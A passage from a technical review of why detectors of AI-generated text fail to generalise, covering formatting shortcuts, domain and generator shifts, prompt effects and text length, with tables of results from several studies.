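| DeBERTa, normalised text | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.227 |

Normalising reduced RoBERTa's gap by about a third, but 0.074 of that reduction came from a lower score on the detector's own collection and only 0.030 from a higher score on the others. A smaller generalisation gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better detector, and developers should report both scores. The table also suggests that formatting explains only part of the gap. Once RoBERTa has lost the formatting cue, its gap is about the same as that of DeBERTa, which never had the cue. The remaining gap of more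 than 0.2 must have other causes.

The researchers also tried to discourage the shortcut without removing it. In training, they gave less weight to texts that the 27-feature classifier already labelled correctly with high confidence. On the arXiv collections, that classifier's confidence was about 99% for almost every text, which left little to learn from, and the detector trained on SemEval's abstracts gave every text the same label. Across all ten collections, RoBERTa's average score on collections it was not trained on was 0.657, lower than with normalising alone.

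Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no sign that the most easily gamed benchmarks produce the detectors that transfer worst. Across collections, the score of the 27-feature classifier had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the HC3 detector depended on formatting. Its correlation with the generalisation gap of detectors trained on the same collections was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their two other measures, the AUROC of the formatting features and the share of verdicts that reformatting reversed, predicted the gap no better.

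With only ten collections, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. The choice of targets may also have hidden one, because a shortcut lowers accuracy only on collections that lack it. Each arXiv collection had the other two among its nine targets, and a detector that relies on line breaks should do well on those, which narrows its average gap. The word-length difference in GPABench2 and CHEAT may also fail to transfer, and normalising the formatting doesn't affect it.

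### Shortcuts in other kinds of text

The line-break problem comes from particular ways of collecting scientific text, but surface cues are also informative elsewhere. *SV-Detect* (2026) tests a logistic regression on simple patterns such as long dashes, bold type, formal connectives like "moreover", casual words like "kinda" and leftover fragments of prompts. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, one of the four benchmarks that Shen and colleagues compared, and 0.88 to 0.91 on another benchmark, DetectRL. The regression was trained and tested on the same datasets, so these figures don't show which patterns would transfer.

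Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, compared the cues that classifiers learn from two datasets, PAN 2025 and COLING 2025. They trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The most influential feature for PAN was the variety of parts of speech. For COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how much a compression program could shrink the text. One of their classifiers, trained on PAN, had an F1 of 0.97 on that dataset and 0.67 on COLING.

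Pudasaini and colleagues then examined the errors of their best COLING classifier on 10,000 texts. The human texts that it wrongly flagged as machine-generated had a median of one paragraph, as did the machine texts that it correctly flagged. The human texts that it classified correctly had a median of 17. The researchers counted every non-empty stretch between line breaks as a paragraph, so an arXiv abstract with wrapped lines would count as a dozen or more. COLING contains many such abstracts, and the paragraph cue is probably in part the same artefact that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found. However, this classifier performed poorly, and a stronger one might use other cues. It flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, and its F1 for the machine class was about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for labelling every text as machine-generated.

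The instructions given to a generator can also create shortcuts. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, applied SHAP to 50 machine-written news articles that a RoBERTa detector had correctly flagged. The words "if", "interested" and "questions", which came from closing lines inviting readers to get in touch, were among those that counted most towards the machine label. The researchers attribute these lines to the habits of chatbots, but they had also told the generators to write for a neighbourhood app, which may have encouraged such lines.

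### Cues that disappear and cues that reverse

In the PAN 2026 task on reasoning texts, Condrey found that the two features that differed most between the classes in training were absent from the test texts. A "Final Answer" heading, typical of the generator DeepSeek-R1, appeared in 93.6% of the training texts, and a tag that marks reasoning appeared in 99.3%. A box around the answer, a convention in mathematics, appeared in 99% of the training texts but only 29% of the test texts.

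Condrey removed five features tied to particular generators and added measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once and the rate at which new words appear as a text gets longer. A program can calculate these measures for any text, and they were available for all the training and test texts. Adding them raised macro-F1 by 0.172 on the validation set but by only 0.009 on the test set. Evidently, a feature that can be measured on new texts won't necessarily help detection there, because the difference between its human and machine values can shrink.

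Condrey suggests distrusting any feature whose definition refers to a specific generator, output format or topic, a precaution that needs no test data. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Condrey worked out the explanation after seeing the test results and describes it as a hypothesis. Condrey's entry in the main PAN detection task used features that followed this rule, and its AUROC was still much lower on the 2026 test set than on the 2025 one.

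A cue can also reverse, marking machine text in one collection and human text in another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models as they processed German texts. Classifiers trained and tested on newspaper articles had a median AUROC of about 0.97. Those trained on newspaper articles and tested on students' chat messages had a median AUROC of 0.34 to 0.37, depending on the model and the activations used. They did worse than chance because they tended to rate the students' own messages as more machine-like than the machine-written imitations. Classifiers trained on the chats did better than chance on the newspaper articles, at 0.60 to 0.73. The collections were small, and the newspaper texts came from only 14 original articles.

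The statistics that zero-shot detectors use can also reverse. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three generators further on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and had them continue passages from the books. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.99 on ChatGPT's texts in M4 but 0.09 on the imitations by one of these generators, Qwen3-4B. The AUROC of a detector based on average token log-probability fell from 0.94 to 0.09. No single threshold on that statistic can work for both collections, so the $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is large for detectors of this kind.

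Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human-written news from Austen's prose and then gave it machine texts. It scored machine-written news as more typical of news than the human articles, and machine imitations of Austen as more typical of Austen than her own writing. A feature can therefore be stronger in machine text than in human text in one genre and weaker in the other.

Gao and colleagues used this reversal to predict how much performance individual detectors would lose. They built artificial texts that kept the reversed feature but had little meaning or style left, and measured how well seven zero-shot detectors separated the classes on them. The results correlated at about 0.85 with the actual changes in performance. This is consistent with Voznyuk and Grabovoy's negative result, because Gao and colleagues compared detectors that faced the same known change of domain, while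 Voznyuk and Grabovoy compared training collections. Finding the feature that reverses requires human and machine texts from the new domain, so the method can't predict losses on a domain that nobody has sampled yet.

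## How much of the drop comes from a new generator, and how much from a new subject?

A new collection usually differs from a detector's training data in both generators and domain, so the total loss doesn't show which of them caused it. Several researchers have separated the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In most of their experiments, the new domain caused the larger loss. The loss from a new generator is less predictable and ranges from nothing to 35 percentage points.

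### The FAID tests

The FAID benchmark includes tests made for this purpose. The machine texts in its training set of theses and abstracts come from four families of generators: GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama (Ta, Van and colleagues, *FAID*, 2025). A detector has to sort each text into one of three classes: human, machine or jointly written.

For the new-generator test, Ta and colleagues took 150 human abstracts from the ordinary test set and generated the machine and joint texts with three new model families, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. For the new-domain test, they used 150 human IELTS essays and kept the original four families. A final test combines the essays with the three new families.

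Shen and colleagues ran a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the English part of all this. The other rows of the table are Ta and colleagues' own results for their detector, also called FAID, and for three earlier designs. All figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Detector | Nothing new | New generators | New domain | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.7 | 92.7 | 72.7 | 67.7 |
| FAID | 95.6 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
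| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3 | 75.7 | 52.8 | 62.9 |
| T5-Sentinel | 93.3 | 86.0 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| SeqXGPT | 85.8 | 72.0 | 40.6 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell 21 points on the essays and one point on the new generators. Its accuracy on the new generators had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, so the one-point drop may be noise.

All five detectors lost more on the new domain than on the new generators, but the loss on the new generators ranged from 1 point to almost 19. LLM-DetectAIve, which lost almost 19, closely resembles the detector that lost 1. Ta and colleagues' version is also a fine-tuned RoBERTa of the same size, but it used the first 256 tokens of a text where Shen and colleagues' detector used 512, and Ta and colleagues' dataset includes Vietnamese texts as well as English ones. Such differences are apparently enough to determine whether a new generator causes a large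 drop. The three new model families also date from the same period as the four in the training data, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so a later or less similar generator could cause a larger drop.

The size of the domain effect also needs care because of the kind of mistake the detectors made. If each of the four families produced one machine text and one joint text per essay, the new-domain test has 150 human texts and 600 of each other class. T5-Sentinel's accuracy there was 55.56%, and its average recall over the three classes was 66.67%. A detector gets those scores if it labels every human essay correctly and puts everything else in a single class. LLM-DetectAIve's scores nearly fit the same pattern. So for at least these two, the loss on essays came mostly from confusing machine texts with joint ones, which a detector with only two classes can't do. Accuracy alone doesn't show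 whether this confusion also accounts for RoBERTa's 21-point loss.

This also explains why T5-Sentinel seems to do slightly better in the last column, where the generators are new as well. With three families instead of four, the same behaviour gives an accuracy of four-sevenths, or 57.1%. The accuracy rose because human essays made up a larger share of the test, not because the detector improved.

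### Changing the prompt, the generator or the domain

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, ran a larger experiment with only two classes. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: arXiv abstracts, Amazon product reviews, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and long answers to questions. Seven generators each wrote a counterpart to every human text with each of six kinds of prompt, for a total of 504,000 machine texts. Three of the generators were different sizes of Qwen, and the others were Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama and Solar.

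The researchers removed repeated whitespace from the human texts, and headings, lists and stock openings such as "Certainly!" from the machine texts. They also told the generators how long each text should be. Line breaks like those Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in other collections therefore can't explain much of the results below.

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a separate detector for every combination of generator, domain and prompt, 168 in all. They did this once with XLM-R and once with a small version of DeBERTa-v3. The detectors were almost perfect on new texts from the same combination they were trained on. The researchers then changed the generator, domain or prompt, one at a time.

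The simplest prompt gave the generator little more than a title and a length. Most of the alternatives made little difference, including prompts to imitate the style of a human text and to criticise and revise a draft. The exception was a prompt that included three human texts from the same domain as examples. Accuracy dropped to between 80% and 89% when a detector trained on texts from this prompt was tested on texts from another, or the reverse. Half of the test texts are human and stay the same whatever the prompt. If a detector still recognises nearly all of them, an accuracy of 80% means that it misses about 40% of the machine texts. A user who pastes a few samples into a chatbot before requesting an essay could lower a detector's accuracy in the same way without trying to evade detection.

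Detectors trained on texts by Qwen or Solar did poorly on texts by Llama, but their accuracy was steadier when the change was between other generators.

Changing the domain lowered accuracy the most. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles by the same generator, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on Amazon reviews or on answers to questions did better on news.

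*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on prompts, from a small test. The detector is a linear support vector machine, a classifier that weighs features and separates the classes with a straight boundary. It uses 284 linguistic features, such as the share of distinct words and the frequency of each part of speech. The test used two sets of comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate opinions. In one set, generators answered a post directly. In the other, which comes from MAGE, they continued a human comment from its first 30 words.

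A detector trained and tested on direct answers had a macro-F1 of 0.988. When trained on direct answers and tested on continuations, it scored 0.873 if both sets contained only OpenAI and LLaMA models, and 0.769 if the continuations came from all 30 models in El Attar and colleagues' version of MAGE. When trained on continuations and tested on direct answers, it scored 0.849 and 0.453 respectively. El Attar and colleagues conclude that matching the model families matters more than matching the prompt. That is a fair reading of the differences, but the change of prompt and collection still lowered macro-F1 by more than 11 points when the families matched.

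The 0.453 is also odd. That detector was trained on OpenAI and LLaMA texts, along with texts from five other families, yet it caught only 26% of machine texts by GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models. Training on the extra families seems to have made it worse at recognising the ones it was tested on.

### Can linguistic features explain the losses?

Xia and colleagues also tried to find out which properties of the texts cause a detector to fail. They measured 80 linguistic features, including verb tenses, the passive voice, individual pronouns, sentence length and readability. To calculate each feature's shift, they took the difference between the human and machine averages in the training texts and subtracted the same difference in the test texts. The passive, for example, has a large shift between two domains if human writers use it far more than the generator does in one and hardly more in the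 other. They then correlated each feature's shift with the detector's accuracy across all pairs of training and test sets.

The correlations with accuracy were modest. When the generator changed, the best predictor for DeBERTa was the share of past-tense verbs, with a correlation of 0.416, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The best predictor for XLM-R was the frequency of the pronoun "it", at 0.385. Qwen and Solar are similar on these two features and Llama differs from both, which is consistent with the poor transfer between Llama and the other two. When the domain changed, the best predictor for both kinds of detector was the passive voice, at about 0.29. When the prompt changed, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.12.

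Some individual cases were much clearer. For product reviews written by Llama, the number of short sentences had a correlation of over 0.7 with accuracy across prompts. With only 36 pairs of prompts per case, the best of 80 unrelated features would reach roughly 0.4 by chance, well below 0.7.

With 80 features, about four should pass the usual 5% significance test even if none has an effect. Xia and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. When the generator changed, 15 features remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for XLM-R. When the prompt changed, two remained significant for DeBERTa and three for XLM-R. When the domain changed, none did, even under a more lenient correction. The researchers suggest that a change of domain alters many properties of the texts at once, so no single feature dominates.

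That may be right, but the method could easily have missed a dominant feature. Four domains and seven generators give 112 pairs of training and test sets for the change of domain, compared with 196 for the change of generator. With 196 pairs, the passive's correlation of 0.296 would have remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. The researchers also kept the sign of each shift, so moving from abstracts to news gives the opposite shift to moving from news to abstracts. If accuracy fell equally in both directions, the correlation would be zero however much the feature mattered. The analysis can therefore find features that lower accuracy more in one direction than the other, but will miss those that lower it equally in both. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is purely correlational, and nobody rewrote the abstracts in the active voice to see whether the detectors improved.

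### Generators from 2025 and 2026

The generators in these controlled experiments are mostly from 2024 or earlier. Pudasaini and colleagues tested two of their detectors on three models that came out after both training datasets. One detector is a support vector machine trained on the PAN 2025 data, and the other is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, trained on the COLING data. The table gives the false-negative rate, the share of machine texts that a detector labels as human:

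| Generator | Texts | PAN detector | COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The PAN detector missed 2.0% of machine texts from familiar generators. Its miss rate was lower on DeepSeek and Gemini but more than ten times higher on GPT-5.2, so unseen generators are not always harder to detect.

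The COLING column is less informative than it looks because the test had no human texts. A program that called everything machine-written would have scored a perfect 0%, and the COLING detector comes close to doing that, having flagged almost three-quarters of the human texts in its own benchmark. Surprisingly, it still missed 18.4% of Gemini's texts, while the other detector missed only one.

*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports that GPT-5 caused trouble for a different kind of detector, CSFG, which analyses how a text moves from one sentence to the next. CSFG works on generators whose transitions vary more than those in human writing. Without any training on them, it had an accuracy of 89.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5's transitions seem to be unusually uniform instead, so the cue points to the wrong label. Adding GPT-5's texts to the training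 data helped but did not fully solve the problem. Adding examples may not repair a detector that relies on a cue the new generator lacks.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compares three generations of language models as both generators and detectors. Second-generation models were about 62% accurate on texts from the first two generations and about 58% accurate on texts from the third. Third-generation models were better detectors overall, but they were also less accurate on the newest texts than on the older ones. First-generation models did badly on all the texts, with an accuracy just over 50%.

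Accuracy differed at least as much between individual generators as between generations. The study's detectors averaged 80% accuracy on texts by Llama 3.3 70B and 72.8% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest generator to detect.

### Transfer between generations of the same family

A detector can score low on a new generator because the generator's texts are so close to human writing that no detector would do well, or because they are easy to recognise, but by cues that older generators' texts didn't have. A detector trained on the new generator's own texts will still score low in the first case, but will score high in the second.

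*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) does this with essays by OpenAI models. Detectors trained on one of the earlier GPT models generally worked on the others, but they did poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5, and vice versa. A detector trained on essays from all the models together detected each model's essays very well, so the essays by o4-mini and GPT-5 were evidently different from the others but no harder to detect. Knowing which company made a model is therefore a poor guide to whether an existing detector will work on it.

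David's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, covers several generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He fine-tuned RoBERTa on the texts of one model at a time, tested it on the others from the same company, and averaged the TPR at 1% FPR over ten random seeds. The detectors had a high TPR on the model they were trained on. Transfer between generations was asymmetric, so a detector trained on one model could work on a second even if a detector trained on the second failed on the first.

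This kind of asymmetry could arise if the older model's text has an obvious pattern that the newer model's text lacks, and both share a subtler one. A detector trained on the older model needs only the obvious pattern and so fails on the newer model, while one trained on the newer model has to learn the subtle pattern, which works on both. This would be another case of a shortcut stopping a detector from learning anything else, though other explanations would also fit. If such cases are common, a developer who can train on only a few generators shouldn't assume that the most easily detected ones will be enough.

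David also tested Binoculars and found that it fails on text from newer models. Binoculars is zero-shot, so it can't have overfitted to text from older generators. Instead, its statistic separates the newer text from human writing less well, although a RoBERTa trained on the newer text can still tell the two apart.

### Thirty models and ten domains

In their main experiment, El Attar and colleagues measured the drop from a new generator and from a new subject on one benchmark. They used the MAGE texts that models had written as continuations and added texts from three more recent models, for a total of 30 models in seven families, across ten domains. They trained their 284-feature detector without one family or one domain, then tested it on the one left out. On average, macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.624 when the family was new and from 0.903 to 0.800 when the domain was new.

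A new generator therefore causes a slightly larger loss than a new subject, 11.7 points against 10.3, contrary to the results from FAID and from Xia and colleagues. Two families of generators account for most of the 11.7 points. Macro-F1 fell by 35 points for EleutherAI's models and by 20 for Meta's OPT models, both much older than ChatGPT's current rivals. The average loss for the other five families was about 5 points.

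OpenAI's models even became easier to detect when the training data left them out, with macro-F1 rising from 0.555 to 0.610. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the detector tested on a familiar family had trained on machine texts from that family alone, while the detector tested on an unfamiliar family had trained on texts from six others. Training on a variety of families seems to have helped more than training on the family being tested.

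The researchers also left out one family and one domain together, which gives 70 combinations. Here the domain mattered more than the family. Averaged over the seven families, macro-F1 ranged from 0.433 on SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) to 0.811 on SciGen (scientific writing). Averaged over the ten domains, it ranged from 0.510 for EleutherAI's models to 0.683 for OPT. The worst single combination was EleutherAI's models on SQuAD, at 0.335, and the best was OPT on SciGen, at 0.872.

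These scores understate how well the detectors could distinguish human from machine text. Human texts outnumber the machine texts from any one family, so a moderate false-alarm rate lowers macro-F1 a lot. Mean recall over the two classes was 0.808, and mean AUROC was still 0.951. The detectors mostly ranked the texts correctly, but their thresholds were wrong for the new material.

A further test shows the two effects side by side. El Attar and colleagues trained on all ten domains and all 30 models, and tested on four new domains with machine texts by GPT-4 and by the much more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. The human texts were the same for both generators. The table shows macro-F1:

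| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Biomedical texts | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.488 | 0.443 |

Replacing GPT-4 with a model several generations newer lowered detection accuracy by 4 to 9 points in three domains and raised it by 1 point in the fourth. Switching from news to dialogue summaries with the same generator lowered it by about 50 points. This suggests that an editor whose detector works well on news has less reason to worry about newer generators than about using the detector on other kinds of text.

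### Is a difficult domain difficult for every detector?

Shen and colleagues also left out MAGE's domains one at a time, keeping the generators the same. The average TPR at 1% FPR was 0.588, compared with 0.801 for the detector trained and tested on all ten domains. Results for individual domains ranged from 0.866 on the ChangeMyView comments to 0.274 on XSum, a collection of short BBC news articles.

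XSum was by far the hardest domain for the fine-tuned RoBERTa and had the lowest AUROC, but it was one of the easiest for El Attar and colleagues' detector. When they left XSum out of the training data, macro-F1 was 0.910, the second-best result of the ten and less than 4 points below the score with XSum included. The ranks aren't strictly comparable, because the two experiments used different metrics and El Attar and colleagues used only continuations, but the contrast is too large for the metric alone to explain. Developers therefore can't rely on another detector's results to tell them which domains will be hard for their own.

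Lexical richness partly explains why the detector built by El Attar and colleagues did well on news. They use the term for three features: the share of distinct words, the number of words that occur nowhere else in the data, and the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Removing these features lowered macro-F1 by 28 points on unseen XSum news texts, the largest loss for any unseen domain, but by only 2 points on unseen SQuAD texts, which are Wikipedia passages. The features carry over to most new domains but are of little use on Wikipedia passages, where the detector also did worst when both the domain and the generators were new.

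### Why a new domain changes the human texts too

Changing the generator doesn't change the human texts, so the false positive rate (FPR) stays the same. CSFG flagged 0.66% of the human texts whether the machine texts came from Claude or Gemini.

A new domain changes both human and machine writing. People write short stories differently from scientific abstracts, and a generator given the same assignment also adapts its style. The boundary a detector has learned between human and machine writing may then no longer separate the two, even if they still differ in the new domain.

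Pudasaini and colleagues report average pronoun rates for the PAN and COLING data. In PAN, pronouns make up 12.4% of the words in human texts, many of which are fiction, and 8.4% in machine texts. A detector trained on PAN could reasonably learn that a text with less than about 10% pronouns is probably machine-written. In COLING, whose human texts include Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, the averages are 7.4% for human texts and 7.1% for machine texts. The detector would therefore classify the typical human text in COLING as machine-written. Lowering the threshold could correct for the lower pronoun rate in human texts, but no threshold on this feature would separate the classes well, because their averages are almost equal.

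El Attar and colleagues measured how much human writing differs between domains. For the ten most informative features, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between each pair of domains, which is the average amount by which the values in one would have to change to match the distribution in the other. Four domains differed most from the rest, mainly in length and related counts: ROCStories (five-sentence stories), HellaSwag (descriptions of everyday events), WritingPrompts (longer fiction) and TLDR (news summaries). Three of these four had the largest losses, between 20 and 23 points, when they were absent from the detector's training data.

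However, the distance between human texts is only a rough guide to the drop. Accuracy fell by just 9 points on WritingPrompts but by 14.5 on SQuAD, even though SQuAD's human texts are close to those of other domains on most features. This distance ignores the machine texts, so it can't show whether the gap between human and machine texts has closed.

A new domain changes the human texts too, which puts writers at greater risk of being wrongly flagged and makes the detector harder to test. As soon as a company releases a new generator, anyone can produce a thousand texts with it and count how many a detector misses. To test a new domain, a developer also needs many texts from it that people certainly wrote themselves, and those are harder to find.

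## What part does text length play?

The four domains that stood out in El Attar and colleagues' comparison of human texts differed from the rest mainly in length. A short text gives a detector less evidence, so accuracy falls even when the training data included the same generator and subject. A detector may also learn to treat length itself as a sign of authorship if the machine texts in its training data are longer or shorter than the human ones.

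### How evidence adds up

Suppose a detector gives each token a number and uses the average as the text's score. In human texts the numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In machine texts the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is the same. A single token is almost useless, but averaging over $n$ independent tokens shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the two classes end up $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution,

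$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because AUROC compares two texts, and both scores vary.

| Tokens | Separation | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC, dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.70 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.85 |
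| 1,600 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 0.98 |

If a developer validates this detector on 400-token texts and a teacher uses it on 100-token answers, its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, although the generator and domain are the same. Even with the best threshold for each length, accuracy on an equal mix of human and machine texts falls from 84% to 69%.

The last column allows for the fact that tokens in real text are not independent. Once a stock phrase has begun, the rest of it is predictable, so its later words add little evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, represent this by multiplying the number of tokens by a ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In their simulation, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.3, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. A text of 400 tokens then contains as much evidence as 215 independent ones. They also derive the length a detector needs:

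$$n^* = \frac{(z_F\, s_H + z_T\, s_M)^2}{\rho\, d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the average per-token numbers of machine and human texts, and $s_H$ and $s_M$ are the standard deviations of those numbers in human and machine texts. A standard normal variable exceeds $z_F$ with a probability equal to the allowed FPR, and is below $z_T$ with a probability equal to the desired TPR. In the example above, the detector needs about 1,000 independent tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at 1% FPR, or almost 1,900 tokens with this much dependence. If a new generator halves the difference between the means, the detector needs four times as much text.

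Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derived a similar result earlier, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but counted whole samples, such as sentences or posts, instead of tokens. They measure how much human and machine writing differ by the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The number of samples that the best possible detector needs grows with $\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\text{AUROC}}$, and is larger when the samples depend on each other. They conclude that detection is possible whenever the two distributions differ at all, given enough samples. That helps someone checking a social media account with hundreds of posts, but a teacher with one short answer can't collect more. The best possible detector also has to know both distributions exactly, which no real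 detector does.

### Measurements at different lengths

Janga and Zhan also tested zero-shot detectors on Wikipedia passages, news and product reviews, with machine texts by Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They cut each passage to its first 10 to 200 tokens. The table shows results for Binoculars and a detector that uses the average log-probability per token. For the TPR columns, they set a separate threshold at each length, aiming for an FPR of 5%. For the FPR columns, they applied the 200-token threshold to every length.

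| Tokens | Log-probability, TPR | Binoculars, TPR | Log-probability, FPR at 200-token threshold | Binoculars, FPR at 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Part of the jump between 100 and 200 tokens comes from a change in the mix of sources. Few of the news articles were long enough, so news made up only 2.5% of the human passages at 200 tokens, compared with a third at other lengths. At 200 tokens, Binoculars detected 42% of the machine-written news, 85% of the reviews and 34% of the Wikipedia passages. Giving the three sources equal weight would lower its TPR from 59% to about 54%.

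The log-probability detector does worse on very short texts than the square-root rule predicts. Its scores for human and machine texts were about one standard deviation apart at 200 tokens. By the square-root rule, the separation at 10 tokens should have been 0.23, but it was about 0.1. A language model has little context for predicting the first few words of a passage, which probably makes them less informative than later words. Janga and Zhan estimate from the 200-token results that this detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at 5% FPR. The estimate is rough because they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

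The rule fits a fine-tuned detector better in *DEER* (2025), which reports F1 scores on stories cut into segments. RoBERTa scored 73.5 on segments of 100 tokens, then 83.9, 88.5 and 89.9 on segments of 200, 300 and 400. If F1 is roughly equal to accuracy here, the rule predicts 81, 86 and 90 for the longer segments, based on the first score. Binoculars started at the same level but hardly improved after 200 tokens, ending at 84.2. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector got worse when student essays were shortened from about 300 words to as few as 50, and that RoBERTa declined the least.

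A fine-tuned detector can also fail on short texts because it has never trained on any. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes an experiment in which accuracy on single sentences rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 93% after researchers added sentences to the training data. The sentences therefore contained enough evidence for detection even before the change in training.

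RoBERTa can do well on very short texts when it has trained on texts of the same length. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports results for a separate RoBERTa trained at each length tested. On arXiv texts, the AUROC was 0.969 at 100 characters and 0.874 at 25. Twenty-five characters is about four words, which seems too few to reveal much about style in general, so the detector may have learned something specific to that collection, such as how its abstracts begin.

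Detectors can also do worse on texts longer than their training texts. *DetectRL* (2024) trained detectors on texts of 160 to 180 words and varied the length of the test texts. Zero-shot detectors improved steadily as the texts got longer. Fine-tuned detectors improved quickly up to the training length and then declined slightly, even though longer texts contain more evidence.

### Thresholds set on longer texts

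In the invented example, a 1% FPR on 400-token texts requires a threshold of 0.116. The scores of 100-token human texts vary twice as much, so 12% of them are above that threshold. In general, let $z_F$ be the value for the FPR that a threshold gives at length $n_0$, defined as before. If the average human score doesn't depend on length, the FPR at length $n$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(z_F\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

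The average Binoculars score of human texts is the same at every length, so the formula should apply. It predicts a false positive rate of 36% at 10 tokens, where Janga and Zhan measured 29.4%.

The log-probability detector errs in the other direction. The average log-probability of human text is −3.46 per token over 200 tokens but −5.48 over 10, and the detector treats lower values as more human. It therefore doesn't flag short human texts as machine-generated, but it also misses nearly all short machine texts. A developer can't tell which of these errors to expect without testing the detector on short texts.

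### When the two classes differ in length

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested how well document length alone separates human-written from machine-generated text in their ten scientific collections. The AUROC was 0.780 for M4's peer reviews and 0.777 for the paper introductions in IDMGSP. In the other eight collections it ranged from 0.488 to 0.669, and the researchers don't consider length a confound there. That seems right for most of them, but CHEAT's 0.669 is high enough for a detector to gain something from length combined with other cues. Collections with related sources can differ a lot, as length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.541 on SemEval's peer reviews, which derive from M4's.

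Whether machine text is longer or shorter than human text also depends on the generator. According to the 2024 survey, ChatGPT tends to write longer answers than people, and detectors trained on such data tend to flag long human texts. *C-ReD* found that some generators write more than people and others less. A detector that learns from one generator to treat long texts as machine-written will therefore make errors on a generator that writes short ones.

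In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) reports that a detector flagged more human passages as machine-written when they were cut short. He trained it on a Kazakh dataset in which machine texts tend to be shorter than human ones. The median length is 153 words for machine texts and 175 for human texts, and 18.5% of machine texts have fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human texts. The detector was a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa, the multilingual version of DeBERTa. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% of those cut to their first 50 words.

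Some of that increase could occur because 50 words contain too little evidence, but another result suggests that the detector also uses length as a shortcut. When Ozaman added texts by two Kazakh models to the training data, the share of flagged 50-word excerpts rose to 82.2%. One of these models, Sherkala, writes fewer than 120 words almost two-thirds of the time. Yet mDeBERTa doesn't depend mainly on length, since its AUROC was still 0.998 on passages of 120 to 220 words. A length shortcut can therefore seriously harm the writers of short texts while barely changing the overall score.

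### Matching the lengths

The usual remedy is to match the two classes by length before training. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla did this in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) for HC3 and for ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with human answers, to which they added answers by Mistral. They paired each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of its own, and dropped any answers left unpaired. This removed 1.1% of HC3, which went from 46,726 texts to 46,210, and 4.7% of ELI5, which went from 30,000 to 28,578.

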